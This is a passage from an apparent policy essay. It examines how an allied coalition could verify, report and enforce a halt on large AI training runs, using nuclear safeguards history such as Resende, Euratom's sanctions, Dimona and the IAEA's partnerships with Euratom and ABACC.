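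In the most intrusive check, the operator keeps records of each job and the inspectors repeat a sample of the work to see whether they get the same result. In the 100,000-chip data centre, a forbidden run would fill about one in 1,600 of the year's server-hours, counting eight chips to a server. If the inspectors had a trustworthy record of what each server did in every hour and repeated 1,100 of those server-hours chosen at random, they would have an even chance of picking part of the forbidden run. A cluster of 100 chips could repeat that much work in less than four days.

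The check would therefore take little computing, but the record has to be genuine, which is why snapshots or network taps matter. Repeating a job can also give slightly different results even when the member has reported it honestly, so inspectors would have to tolerate small mismatches without letting a cheat exploit them. The work also has to be repeated in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak it. Scher and Thiergart consider such a data centre hard to achieve. Harack and colleagues include one in their plan, alongside narrow-purpose verification hardware in each member's data centres.

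Being allies might help countries most in setting up this shared data centre. They could plausibly agree to put it in a member country with no major AI developer, under joint security, whereas the United States and China would argue over every detail of its security and equipment. It is less certain that companies would then send their weights there, and the closest nuclear precedent is discouraging.

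### What Brazil hid at Resende

In 2000 Brazil's state nuclear company hired the navy to build a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, using centrifuges, which spin fast to separate out the lighter uranium needed for fuel. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that Brazil called its design unique because it used two magnetic bearings instead of one. According to MercoPress' *Nuclear plant inspectors in Brazil* (2004), the science minister, Eduardo Campos, said that the technology had cost over a billion dollars and that the machines were 30% more efficient.

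In the spring of 2004, IAEA inspectors found parts of a Brazilian uranium enrichment plant covered up. Brazilian officials told them they could test the uranium going in and out and take measurements around the site. But the officials said competitors might steal the design of the machines if inspectors saw them. Hardly anyone involved thought Brazil was building a bomb. Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites* quotes an American official who expressed "a terrific amount of confidence in Brazil". IAEA officials were annoyed mainly because Iran and North Korea might cite the precedent.

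The IAEA had a technical reason to look inside, because the way pipes connect the centrifuges affects how far they enrich uranium. Its spokeswoman said inspectors needed to see the centrifuges to be sure nobody could divert nuclear technology. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* notes that the agency asked for similar access in other countries.

Brazil presented a new proposal in Vienna that September. On 18 October it announced that inspectors could see the pipes and valves, while panels would still hide everything else. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* reports that the IAEA sent experts from the United States, France and South Africa the next day, and that Brazilian and ABACC officials joined them. In November the IAEA and ABACC tested a way of checking the plant's design from photographs, and it worked well enough for them to verify the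 first group of centrifuges.

On 25 November the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. He said it would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercially sensitive parts of the plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*. Under the apparent terms, as Squassoni and Fite describe them, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first of four planned modules but had to redesign the casings for the later ones, and the IAEA would add surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the centrifuges. The plant officially opened in May 2006.

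This is managed access, which lets inspectors confirm compliance without seeing protected secrets. Some critics thought Brazil restricted access too much. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argues that the screen would make the IAEA's job harder, if not impossible, and was unnecessary because the agency had long protected commercial secrets. ElBaradei's judgement probably deserves more weight because his inspectors had tried the method, though he also had reasons to want the dispute to end.

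### What the friendly inspectors saw

ABACC's report for 2004 describes a procedure for checking the first group of centrifuges "without visual access", which ABACC and the IAEA tested together. Argentina and Brazil had been inspecting each other for over a decade by then, so ABACC's inspectors should have had the best chance of seeing the centrifuges. But the report gives no sign that Argentine inspectors saw anything that the IAEA's experts did not.

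Friendship seems to have made agreement faster. In September 2003, more than a year before ElBaradei's announcement, ABACC's secretariat and Brazil agreed on how to inspect the plant, and the later talks with the IAEA started from that agreement. But a group of specialists reviewed the plan for ABACC's Commission in early 2004 and recommended additional measures, which Brazil accepted. The first agreement between friends was apparently not strict enough, although the report does not describe the added measures.

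ABACC's staff have treated this restraint as a strength. Peixoto (2010), in *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, lists the protection of sensitive technological and commercial information among ABACC's major achievements. In 2004, ABACC and the IAEA tested a "go/no-go" system at Aramar, the navy's enrichment centre, that used software to interpret neutron measurements taken near the centrifuges. As the name suggests, such an instrument can give inspectors a pass or a fail without showing them the design. ABACC made four unannounced inspections that year, all at Aramar and all with the IAEA. The IAEA made one more there without ABACC.

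Allies could apply parts of the Resende compromise to data centres. Inspectors might see the cabling and power supply, the equivalent of Resende's pipes and valves, but not the contents of the chips. Meters could measure the data entering and leaving, though this would reveal less than metering uranium does. An enrichment plant cannot create or destroy uranium, so the amounts going in and coming out reveal a good deal about what happened inside. Data flows don't constrain a data centre's computation in the same way, and a forbidden model can stay in the building.

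Resende also shows how managed access can conflict with surprise inspections. Brazil reportedly worried that two hours would not be enough time to cover its centrifuges before inspectors came in. An AI company would want a similar delay to protect its customers' data, but 100,000 chips could do a third of a forbidden run in two hours. Continuous monitoring would ease this conflict, because the company would gain little from the delay if a sealed device had already recorded what the chips were doing.

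### Whether competitors would be more guarded than rivals

Two of the three countries that sent experts to Resende, the United States and France, sold enrichment services and together held 55% of the world market, according to Squassoni and Fite. Both were friendly to Brazil, but Brazil still hid its machines from their nationals, even those working for the IAEA, to protect itself against competitors.

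When the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile plants under the INF Treaty, they were military enemies but not commercial competitors, the opposite of the relationship among allies in an AI halt coalition. An American missile maker had military secrets to protect, but no reason to fear that a Soviet inspector would help another company undercut its prices.

A competing ally would probably get more access to American AI developers than China would, but less than an ally with no AI developer of its own. China is both a rival and a competitor, so an American developer would have military as well as commercial reasons to keep Chinese inspectors out. The developer could also sue a French company that used stolen secrets with some hope of winning, but would have much less hope of winning such a case in China.

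Under a halt, nobody would be allowed to train a better model, so the best existing weights would become irreplaceable, and a company that had fallen behind could catch up only by copying them. A company might therefore guard its weights more closely after joining a halt, even from countries it trusts. But it could worry less about inspectors seeing its training plans, since it would have no large runs planned.

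Anthropic's decision to give METR employee-like access shows that a developer will admit outsiders it has chosen. METR neither sells a competing model nor reports to a foreign government. A coalition could therefore let companies object to individual inspectors, as long as no company could reject every candidate.

### A trial that could settle it

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes, such as voluntary commitments by companies, and for red teaming, in which skilled people try to beat a system before it goes into use. Such a trial could also test whether allies would grant each other's inspectors access. The design below is an inference, not their proposal.

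Several American companies would each offer a working section of a data centre with 1,000 chips, real models and real customers. The section has to hold something valuable, because otherwise the company could open everything and the trial would prove nothing. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes 5.6 hours on 1,000 chips, as long as a run of 10^24 FLOP takes on 100,000 chips. The organisers could therefore study the timing problem at a hundredth of the size without breaking the ban.

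Four teams would ask for access, one from each combination of friendship and competition:

| | Has competing AI developers | Has few or none |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | France | Norway |
| Rival | China | Russia |

Each team would request the same checks, from reviewing sales records to re-running work. The organisers would note what each company granted, how long it took to agree and what conditions it set, and they would count a refusal as a result.

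The teams would then have to find forbidden training with whatever access they had received. Over 40 days, a red team would hide a 10^22 run on 20 randomly chosen days, and the inspectors would say each evening whether they thought one had taken place. A team that could detect only half of the runs would have about a 2% chance of finding 15 or more of the 20. The organisers would also have to count false alarms on the other 20 days, because a team that raised the alarm every evening would be credited with finding every run. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the computing would cost each company about $3 million.

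If the French and Norwegian teams both got much further than the Chinese and Russian ones, that would show that companies give allies deeper access. If the French team did no better than the Russian one while the Norwegians saw far more, commercial competition would matter more than alliance, and a coalition should recruit its inspectors from members without large AI companies. The allied teams might also see more but find no more of the hidden runs. Companies would then be exposing their secrets without improving detection, and allies would need the same sealed devices as rivals.

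## Whether allies report and punish each other's breaches

Finding a breach helps only if someone reports it and the coalition then acts. An inspector who found forbidden training in an American data centre might report to a Japanese official whose country relies on American troops. That official could drop the matter on the grounds that the run was small, the evidence uncertain and the timing bad. A rival would be tempted to accuse the United States, because it would risk little by doing so and might be able to use the accusation as propaganda.

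### Euratom's nine known sanctions

Euratom's inspectors must report any infringement to the European Commission under Article 82 of the Euratom Treaty. The Commission then decides whether to punish the operator, since Article 83 says only that it "may" do so. It can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the operator under outside administration for up to four months, or take away nuclear material.

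Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists eight such decisions, all made between 1990 and 2006. It omits a ninth, the European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021* (2021), which warned a Portuguese research centre for having no reliable accounts of its nuclear material.

| Year | Operator | Country | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | ANF Lingen | Germany | Administration |
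| 1992 | UKAEA Dounreay | Britain | Warning |
| 1994 | Escuela Técnica Superior | Spain | Warning |
| 1994 | ATUE Cadarache | France | Warning, unpublished |
| 1996 | Jenson Tungsten | Britain | Warning |
| 1997 | Enusa Juzbado | Spain | Warning |
| 2005 | UKAEA Harwell | Britain | Warning, unpublished |
| 2006 | British Nuclear Group Sellafield | Britain | Warning |
| 2021 | CTN | Portugal | Warning |

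Inspectors had been working for 30 years before the first of these decisions. At least one operator very likely made a serious mistake in that time, so the Commission probably dealt with earlier breaches privately. There may also be later cases that neither source mentions.

### The pallet that ANF lost

Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF) made reactor fuel at Lingen in Germany, using uranium from its parent company in Richland, Washington. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes how ANF sent some of it back by accident. On 8 May 1990 workers left a pallet outside, near the storage area for empty containers, and forgot about it. Three days later another employee loaded it onto a lorry with a shipment of empties. The man in charge saw labels warning of radioactive material, assumed they were out of date and replaced them with labels saying the containers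 were empty.

The pallet held about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. It flew from Luxembourg to Seattle and reached Richland on 15 May, where a routine radiation check revealed the contents. ANF told the Commission the next day. The shipment was less than 0.2 effective kilograms, and advance notice of an export was usually required only from one effective kilogram, but the rules specific to ANF required notice of smaller exports too.

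The European Commission accepted that this was an accident. ANF's last annual inventory had differed from its books by only about 0.1% of its stock. But the Commission still considered a warning too mild, and it put the company under administration for four months, for safeguards only. Its *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* appointed Etienne Van der Stricht and two deputies as administrators, with the German government's agreement. They could see every document and give any instruction to managers or staff. They started work 97 days after ANF reported its mistake.

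ANF appealed in October, which automatically suspended the sanction. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) restored it on 7 December, two weeks before it was due to end. The suspension probably made little practical difference, because ANF had not objected to the administration continuing. But a company determined to resist could have used the same rule to escape half the sanction.

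Seven years later a Spanish fuel company, Enusa, made almost the same mistake and received only a warning. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 December 1997* (1997), Enusa shipped six drums of uranium to General Electric in North Carolina among containers it thought were empty. An employee had already noticed that the drums were missing, but deleted them from the inventory list and told nobody. The Commission gave Enusa credit for having had no serious problems since 1986. But ANF had returned the empty containers from over 350 consignments since 1979 without a similar error, so the difference in punishment is hard to justify.

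In both cases the American recipient found the uranium before Euratom did. Euratom matches shipments with receipts, but this could not catch either mistake because neither sender had declared a shipment. The recipients, General Electric and ANF's parent company, had no reason to hide the mistakes. If two companies conspired to move chips secretly, neither would report it, and a coalition would have to count the chips to discover that some were missing.

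### The long argument over Sellafield

The state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) ran Sellafield, on England's north-west coast. Building B30 there stored used fuel under water. Nuclear Engineering International put the plutonium in the building at about 1.3 tonnes, including some 400 kilograms in sludge at the bottom. Inspectors could not check the plutonium properly because the water was too murky and the radiation too strong. They had complained about the accounts for many years.

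In this case the Commission acted against a government, announcing on 30 March 2004 that Britain had to produce an action plan (European Commission, *Nuclear safeguards*, 2004). BNFL sent information by the June deadline, but the energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, dismissed it as having "no clear timetable, no detail . . . no money" (The Irish Times, *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield*). On 3 September she referred Britain to the Court of Justice (European Commission, *Nuclear safety at Sellafield*, 2004). The British minister Nigel Griffiths replied that his government wanted a "full and co-operative dialogue" (Hansard, 2004).

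The next sanction was against BNFL's operating company, British Nuclear Group Sellafield. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) warned the company that its accounting and reporting were inadequate, without finding that any material had been lost or diverted. A year earlier, nearly 30 kilograms of plutonium at the site had been unaccounted for, almost four times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its yardstick. But the Commission told edie that this had not directly prompted the warning. Measurement errors can produce a gap that large in a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium.

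The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'* reported that Sellafield had four months to correct its procedures and then six to prove that the changes worked. Sellafield instead sued on 27 April 2006, which suspended the warning after ten weeks in force, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010). The deadlines were meant to run from the decision's publication, but the Commission did not publish the decision until September 2006.

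The two sides then agreed to pause the case. Their representatives met regularly, settled on a list of improvements and reviewed progress. Commission staff checked the results on site, and in August 2009 the Commission withdrew the warning. The company improved its accounts, but it took three and a half years.

### Whether punishing companies avoids punishing governments

All nine sanctions fell on operators, who keep the accounts and are the only parties Article 83 applies to. That is a simpler explanation than the Commission preferring not to confront governments. States come under Article 82, which the Commission used against Britain over B30.

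Punishing an operator can also embarrass its government. UKAEA was a British public body, and the state owned BNFL. Five of the nine sanctions were in Britain and France, the two members with nuclear weapons. The Commission therefore did not target only weak countries, which is reasonable evidence of its independence.

The published decisions on ANF, Dounreay, Enusa and Sellafield all concern poor records, and none finds that anyone diverted material. They show that a common inspectorate will punish an ally's careless company, but they don't show that it would expose an ally's secret programme. Placing a company under administration also requires the government and the Commission to agree on who will run it. Germany had no reason to protect ANF, but a government that had ordered a breach could block administration by refusing to agree on anyone.

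In an AI halt, if a company broke the limit without its government's knowledge, an administrator could stop training and secure the records while the company continued to serve customers. But the coalition would need to appoint one within hours, because even 1,000 H100s could finish four forbidden runs in the time Euratom took to install ANF's administrators. Appeals should not suspend the order to stop. For a breach by a government, the coalition would need a sanction it could apply without that government's help, such as stopping chip deliveries.

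### What American visitors missed at Dimona

The United States inspected Israel, a friendly country, in the 1960s and failed to discover its nuclear weapons programme. Israel was building a reactor with French help near Dimona, in the Negev desert. In December 1960, an American intelligence committee concluded that the site would include a plutonium plant tied to weapons. According to Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb*, later American reports treated the question as unresolved until the late 1960s.

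Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* recounts how President Kennedy insisted on periodic inspections of Israel's reactor at Dimona. American teams visited eight times between 1961 and 1969. The Israelis showed them the reactor and laboratories and told them the work was peaceful. The teams never found the underground plant where Israel separated plutonium from used fuel. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there, revealed the plant to a British newspaper in 1986.

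Israel kept control over the American visits to Dimona. In April 1963 Washington asked for full access twice a year, starting in May. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion offered one visit a year, starting late that year or early the next, according to the State Department memorandum by Brubeck (1963), in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*. His successor, Levi Eshkol, tried to postpone the following inspection until after the elections of November 1965, which would have left Dimona unvisited for nearly two years. He eventually accepted one in January 1965, but he rejected the American guidelines for it and allowed one day instead of the two Washington wanted, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

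The visitors left reassured about Israel's intentions, but *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) notes that some American officials were not convinced. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, had no access to the inspection, but after a private trip to Israel that January, he told American diplomats in Tel Aviv that the country had already started building nuclear weapons.

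Kennedy pressed Israel tenaciously, according to the National Security Archive's account of his letters. In July 1963 he warned Eshkol that American support would be in serious jeopardy without reliable information about Dimona. Later administrations accepted the limited visits. In September 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Israel would not test or announce a weapon and Washington would stop pressing it, and the inspections ended. By then Israel had the bomb, and a public accusation would have harmed relations without disarming it.

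*How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) treats the case as one of deception. The doubts inside the American government suggest that politics mattered too, because officials who wanted a definite answer could have insisted on a longer and less restricted visit. The case shows how easily a friendly government can settle for an inspection too weak to uncover anything unwelcome. It is an imperfect test for a halt coalition, since Israel had no treaty alliance with the United States and had signed no treaty against building nuclear weapons.

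### The agency that never inspected French nuclear weapons

The Western European Union, a defence alliance of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries, also inspected its own members. It was created in 1954 so that West Germany could rearm without frightening its neighbours. West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The alliance's Agency for the Control of Armaments, based in Paris, was to check that West Germany kept this promise and how many weapons of certain types each member held on the European mainland.

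Britain's home territory was outside the system, and NATO was responsible for inspecting forces under its own command. The agency also had trouble entering private factories. A 1957 convention would have given inspectors a legal right of entry and let companies protect their interests in court, but it never took effect because France did not ratify it, so the agency had to arrange its visits with the companies in advance.

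France's nuclear weapons were the most serious omission. The 1954 agreement let members other than West Germany make them, but once production began, the alliance's Council was supposed to set a limit on their stocks by majority vote. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and went on to build an arsenal, but the Council never set a limit and the agency never inspected the weapons.

France announced its programme, so the other members didn't need an inspector to discover it. They had a rule and enough votes to apply it, but confronting France would have split the alliance. A halt coalition could face the same difficulty if its strongest member openly exceeded the training limit and cited national security. Automatic penalties would help, because the other members would then need a majority to excuse the breach rather than to punish it.

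### The cost of accusing a friend

A government that finds a breach has to compare what it would gain by stopping it with what the accusation would cost. Suppose stopping the breach is worth B to the accuser, the group acts on an accusation with probability a, and the accusation costs the accuser C in lost trade, intelligence or protection whether or not the group acts. The accuser gains on average by reporting only if:

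a × B > C

With invented values of 100 for B and 60 for C, a government that expected the group to act half the time would stay silent, because 50 is less than 60. If it expected action 80% of the time, it would report. A coalition that rarely punishes anyone will therefore hear about fewer breaches.

The accuser also bears the whole loss from making an accusation, while the other members share the benefit. In a coalition of ten, nine members might each gain 100 if the tenth stopped cheating. Even if an accusation had only a 50% chance of leading to action, their combined expected benefit would be 450, far more than the accuser's loss of 60. But each would prefer that another member make the accusation, so possibly none would.

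Governments would also disagree about B. A government that thinks secret training could kill everyone would accept almost any diplomatic quarrel to stop it, while one that thinks the danger is exaggerated may see a training run slightly above the limit as a technicality. Small breaches by well-liked members would be the easiest to ignore, and ignoring several would make the limit less credible.

The chance that a breach leads to a response is the product of three probabilities:

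probability of a response = chance of finding it × chance of reporting it once found × chance of acting once reported

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Who inspects | Find | Report | Act | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Rivals | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Friends with automatic reporting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

In this example, friends find twice as many breaches as rivals but respond to slightly fewer, because they report less than half of what they find. This ranking depends on the assumptions, and friends would do better than rivals if they reported 48% of what they found. Still, the example suggests that an inspectorate should not be judged only by how much access it has.

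Automatic reporting, as in the triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, doubles the friends' result. A breach would also be less likely to go unreported under a common inspectorate than under cross-inspection, where the inspectors' own government could hear about it first and keep it quiet.

Even a response rate of 0.32 is below the 0.5 needed to deter a state with as much to gain as to lose. With automatic reporting, the group would have to act on more than 78% of reports to reach 0.5. Better inspection alone could not raise the rate that far. If allies found every breach and reported 80% of them but acted on only half of those reports, the rate would be 0.4.

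### When allies correct a breach quietly

A government that says nothing in public about an ally's breach may still have acted on it privately. Allies have more ways to put pressure on each other than rivals do, including arms sales, intelligence, loans and military protection. A leader can also give way in private without appearing to surrender.

The United States has pressured allies into stopping nuclear weapons programmes. In the mid-1970s it pushed South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium. In 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA revealed secret weapons work, it made Taiwan shut down a research reactor. Both governments depended on American support, which the United States could threaten to withdraw. A small ally that discovered a secret American AI training programme could make no comparable threat.

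Euratom's experience suggests that quiet correction works slowly when the pressure is mild. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) describes how inspectors told the operator of a plant at Dounreay, a Scottish nuclear site, in March 1991 that its accounts omitted some transfers of uranium. The operator modified the plant, but the unrecorded transfers continued and the inspectors complained again. The operator shut the plant in December, nine months after the first complaint, after its own stocktaking found far too large a gap in the accounts. Recounting later removed most of the gap.

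In the invented example, friends find but do not report 48% of breaches when reporting is not automatic. If private pressure ends half of those, it stops 24% of all breaches, in addition to the 16% that the group stops openly. The total of 40% is higher than the 32% stopped by automatic reporting alone, so a coalition that forced every problem into the open could stop fewer breaches.

But quiet correction is a weak deterrent, because a member that stops cheating after a private warning loses only its secret programme. In this example, cheating would succeed 60% of the time and be punished only 16% of the time, so deterring it would take a punishment at least 3.75 times as large as the gain. With automatic reporting, and private pressure on the few breaches that still went unreported, members would stop the same 40% of attempts but punish twice as many. A punishment 1.9 times as large as the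 gain would then be enough.

Private settlements also hide breaches from the other members. If the United States persuaded Britain to close a secret cluster and told nobody, Canada would still believe that Britain had never cheated. The two governments might settle for less than the coalition needed, for example by closing the cluster but letting Britain keep the model it had trained.

A coalition could combine the two approaches by making the report automatic but briefly confidential. The inspectorate would immediately order the machines stopped, tell the accused government and give it perhaps a week to explain the finding or correct the breach. It would then send every member the evidence and the outcome, even if the matter had been settled. This would let allies resolve honest mistakes without a public quarrel while preventing any government from concealing a breach to protect an ally.

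## Whether outsiders would believe a coalition that inspects itself

A coalition could report every breach to all its members and still fail to convince anyone else. If British and Japanese inspectors announced that American companies had stopped training, China would have to consider that they might be covering for an ally whose protection both countries rely on. The coalition would need China to believe them, because China would be unlikely to stop its own companies if it thought American ones were still training in secret.

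Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for over fifty years. Euratom and ABACC inspect for their own members, while the IAEA has to reassure the rest of the world, and it has never simply accepted either body's findings.

### How the IAEA came to check Euratom's work

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their civil nuclear material. Euratom's members already had their own inspection system and wanted to keep it. According to Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, they suggested the treaty provision that lets states make safeguards agreements with the IAEA as a group. When they signed the treaty, they announced that any such agreement must not affect Euratom's rights and duties.

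In April 1973 the IAEA, Euratom and seven Euratom member states signed a compromise known as INFCIRC/193. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany…* (1973) requires the agency to take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is and avoid unnecessary duplication. But the agency must also verify Euratom's findings with its own measurements and observations.

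A protocol to the agreement divides the work. Every month, Euratom sends the IAEA any changes to its central accounts. It also tells the IAEA in advance what its inspectors will check, so that the IAEA can decide which visits to attend. IAEA inspectors come at the same time as Euratom's and only watch them where that is enough. They can make other checks if the two bodies planned them or if something essential and urgent comes up. Euratom hands over its working papers from the inspections the IAEA attended and its reports on the others.

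These rules favour the regional inspectorate. As long as Euratom does its share, the agreed amount of inspection at each plant is normally also the maximum. But the IAEA's board does not need proof of cheating to report a problem to every IAEA member and to the UN Security Council. It can do so if the IAEA cannot verify that all the material is still in peaceful use. An AI coalition could give an outside body the same right, so that a member could not defeat an inspection by making it inconclusive.

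### From two inspectors per job to one

At plants with natural or low-enriched uranium, the IAEA initially sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, so that they could follow everything Euratom's inspectors did. At enrichment plants, and at plants handling plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two bodies formed joint teams. These were supposed to save effort, but Mildenstein writes that they led to systematic duplication. In 1991 a review by both organisations found that the IAEA was using far more inspectors in Euratom's territory, where Euratom was already inspecting, than elsewhere.

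In April 1992 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and the European energy commissioner, António Cardoso e Cunha, agreed on a New Partnership Approach. Its main rule is "one job, one person", with quality checks so that each organisation can rely on the other's work. They also share laboratories, training and research, and replace inspectors with instruments where they can. Each organisation still decides what it needs to know and reaches its own conclusion.

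Suppose an inspection involves 100 tasks. If the IAEA and Euratom each do all of them, they perform 200 in total. If each does half and repeats a tenth of the other's tasks, they perform 110, a reduction of 45%. The IAEA then does only 55 of the tasks itself and has to trust Euratom for the other 45. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two IAEA officials, reported significant savings in practice.

The IAEA accepted this bargain after working alongside Euratom for almost two decades. China is unlikely to let an American count chips on its behalf in the first year of a halt, so a coalition should plan to pay for duplicate inspections until outsiders trust its inspectors.

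The IAEA and Euratom still disagree about how much the IAEA should do alone. The IAEA announces some random inspections only 24 to 48 hours ahead, and Euratom has to attend them, so Euratom keeps inspectors on stand-by. The IAEA has also made some visits without telling the European Commission beforehand. It now assesses each state as a whole, whereas Euratom is responsible for a region. *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards* describes a joint group, set up in 2011 to review their cooperation, and the Commission's view that the IAEA should consider regional factors too. China would probably prefer the IAEA's state-by-state approach, because it would want to know whether the United States was complying, and compliance by nine other allies would do little to reassure it.

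### The four-party agreement

Argentina and Brazil invited the IAEA in much sooner. On 13 December 1991, less than five months after founding ABACC, they signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that put all their nuclear material under both agencies' safeguards. It took effect on 4 March 1994. Marzo and colleagues explain that the two governments wanted to show other countries that their programmes were peaceful. Neither had yet joined the NPT when they signed. After Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, the IAEA accepted the existing agreement as meeting their obligations under the treaty.

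The IAEA's terms with ABACC, the Argentine-Brazilian inspection agency, resemble its terms with Euratom. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, the IAEA verifies the results of the common accounting system, and each agency draws its own conclusions. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes joint inspections by IAEA and ABACC staff. The agencies have agreed on about forty sets of procedures for using the same equipment, and they plan their purchases together.

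ABACC also helped the IAEA gain access to military sites. Kassenova (2014), in *An Evolving Identity*, reports that ABACC concentrated on these sites at first because the IAEA could not yet enter them. ABACC worked out an inspection method that the Brazilian navy would accept, and the IAEA adopted the same method after a long negotiation. Carlos Feu Alvim, a former secretary of ABACC, told Kassenova that the early period was "very comfortable" because the IAEA was absent and glad that ABACC was there.

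### The dispute over the Additional Protocol

In the early 1990s the IAEA discovered it had missed secret nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea, where its inspectors had mainly checked what governments declared. In 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to existing safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it reports on nuclear research, every building at its nuclear sites, trade in related equipment and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with two to 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. The IAEA says it needs such a protocol to be sure a state has no undeclared material or activities.

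The protocol has proved useful in Europe, where it took effect in 2004. The Portuguese research centre that the European Commission warned in 2021 had reported some nuclear material as used up or thrown away, but IAEA inspectors using the protocol's wider access found it badly stored on the site. The IAEA took no action against Portugal, but the Commission based its warning on the IAEA's findings. Neither body suspected a weapons programme. Still, outside inspectors had found material that was missing from Euratom's accounts, and Euratom had the power to punish the operator.

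Argentina and Brazil had not signed an additional protocol when Kassenova wrote in 2014. Brazil's main objection was that states without nuclear weapons kept accepting new duties while the nuclear powers retained their arsenals. Some Brazilians also feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets or learn the location of the nuclear-powered submarine the navy was developing. Others considered ABACC sufficient, and Alvim thought the protocol would in practice mean abandoning ABACC.

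Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, disputed the point about secrets. He told Kassenova that a centrifuge's casing normally hides its sensitive parts, that the protocol allows managed access, and that to his knowledge inspectors had never leaked such information. Brazil had nevertheless hidden its centrifuges at Resende.

Brazil never quite ruled out signing the protocol. In 2004 its ambassador in Washington said the government was reviewing it, but called it "not a one-size-fits-all agreement", according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections*. Huntington's *Brazilian Regulator Denies Uranium Claims* reports that a year later the head of Brazil's nuclear commission said the government was studying it again. He suggested that Brazil might in turn ask whether the nuclear powers were keeping their promise to disarm.

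Alvim proposed that Argentina and Brazil instead ban separated plutonium and keep uranium enrichment at or below 20%, with some allowance for errors at industrial plants. Inspectors would take swipe samples at declared sites and sample elsewhere if a result was suspicious. This would be less intrusive than the protocol, but a secret plant could escape notice if it left no traces at a declared site.

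### How suppliers treated ABACC

In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most nuclear exports, began requiring an additional protocol from buyers of the most sensitive technology, which is used to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. It made an exception for countries with a regional accounting arrangement and appropriate safeguards agreed with the IAEA, which in practice meant Argentina and Brazil. Both had insisted on the exception, and both belonged to the group, which decides by consensus.

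The exception applies "pending" adoption of a protocol, which implies that it is temporary. But Brazil's foreign ministry presented the decision as recognition that the four-party agreement was an alternative to the protocol. Kassenova quotes an unnamed Brazilian official who denied that the wording obliged Brazil to sign the protocol. An AI coalition that wanted a temporary exception to end would have to set an end date.

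### A foundation for outside checks or a shield against them

Regional inspection has made the IAEA's work easier. Euratom gives the IAEA central accounts and trained colleagues, and ABACC found a way to inspect naval plants before the IAEA could enter them. Marzo and colleagues argue that regional systems can make global safeguards more efficient and effective. They work for ABACC, but the IAEA's savings in Europe support their argument.

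Brazil's use of ABACC supports the opposite view. ABACC can verify only what Brazil and Argentina declare, yet Brazil cited it as a reason to refuse the IAEA wider powers to search for undeclared work. The suppliers' exception then made it easier for Brazil to keep refusing.

ABACC was probably not the main cause of the refusal. Kassenova also lists Algeria, Egypt, Syria and Venezuela among the countries without a protocol, and none of them had a comparable regional inspectorate. The EU states accepted the protocol despite having Euratom. But ABACC gave Argentina and Brazil a respectable argument for refusing, and an exception that the other four did not get. Regional inspection therefore protects countries from scrutiny when outsiders accept it in place of a check it does not perform. Outsiders would make the same mistake with an AI halt if they accepted the coalition's chip counts as proof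 that it had no hidden data centres.

### What evidence China could check for itself

China would learn little from a clean report that the coalition would probably publish whether or not it was hiding something. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that the coalition is protecting a secret American programme. If the coalition would always report that all was well when there was no such programme, and would do so 90% of the time when it was protecting one, a clean report would lower China's estimate only to about 18%. If an independent auditor who could expose 70% of such programmes found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 7%.

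Nuclear practice suggests three ways to provide better evidence. Applying them to AI is an inference.

| Method | What China would see | What it might learn about companies | How the coalition could still cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese observers | Coalition inspectors at work | Building layout, equipment and staff | Stage the visit or display false data |
| Shared instruments | Readings from meters in data centres | The size and timing of large jobs | Tamper with the meters |
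| Outside auditor | The auditor's conclusions | Little, unless the auditor leaks | Mislead the auditor |

**Observers** would be most useful for counting chips, because they could pick a server at random and watch someone open it. They would be much less useful for checking what the chips were doing. A Chinese engineer watching a British inspector read a screen would have no way to know whether the software was showing the chips' real activity. American companies would also resist Chinese observers more than any other method, since the observers would report directly to a rival government.

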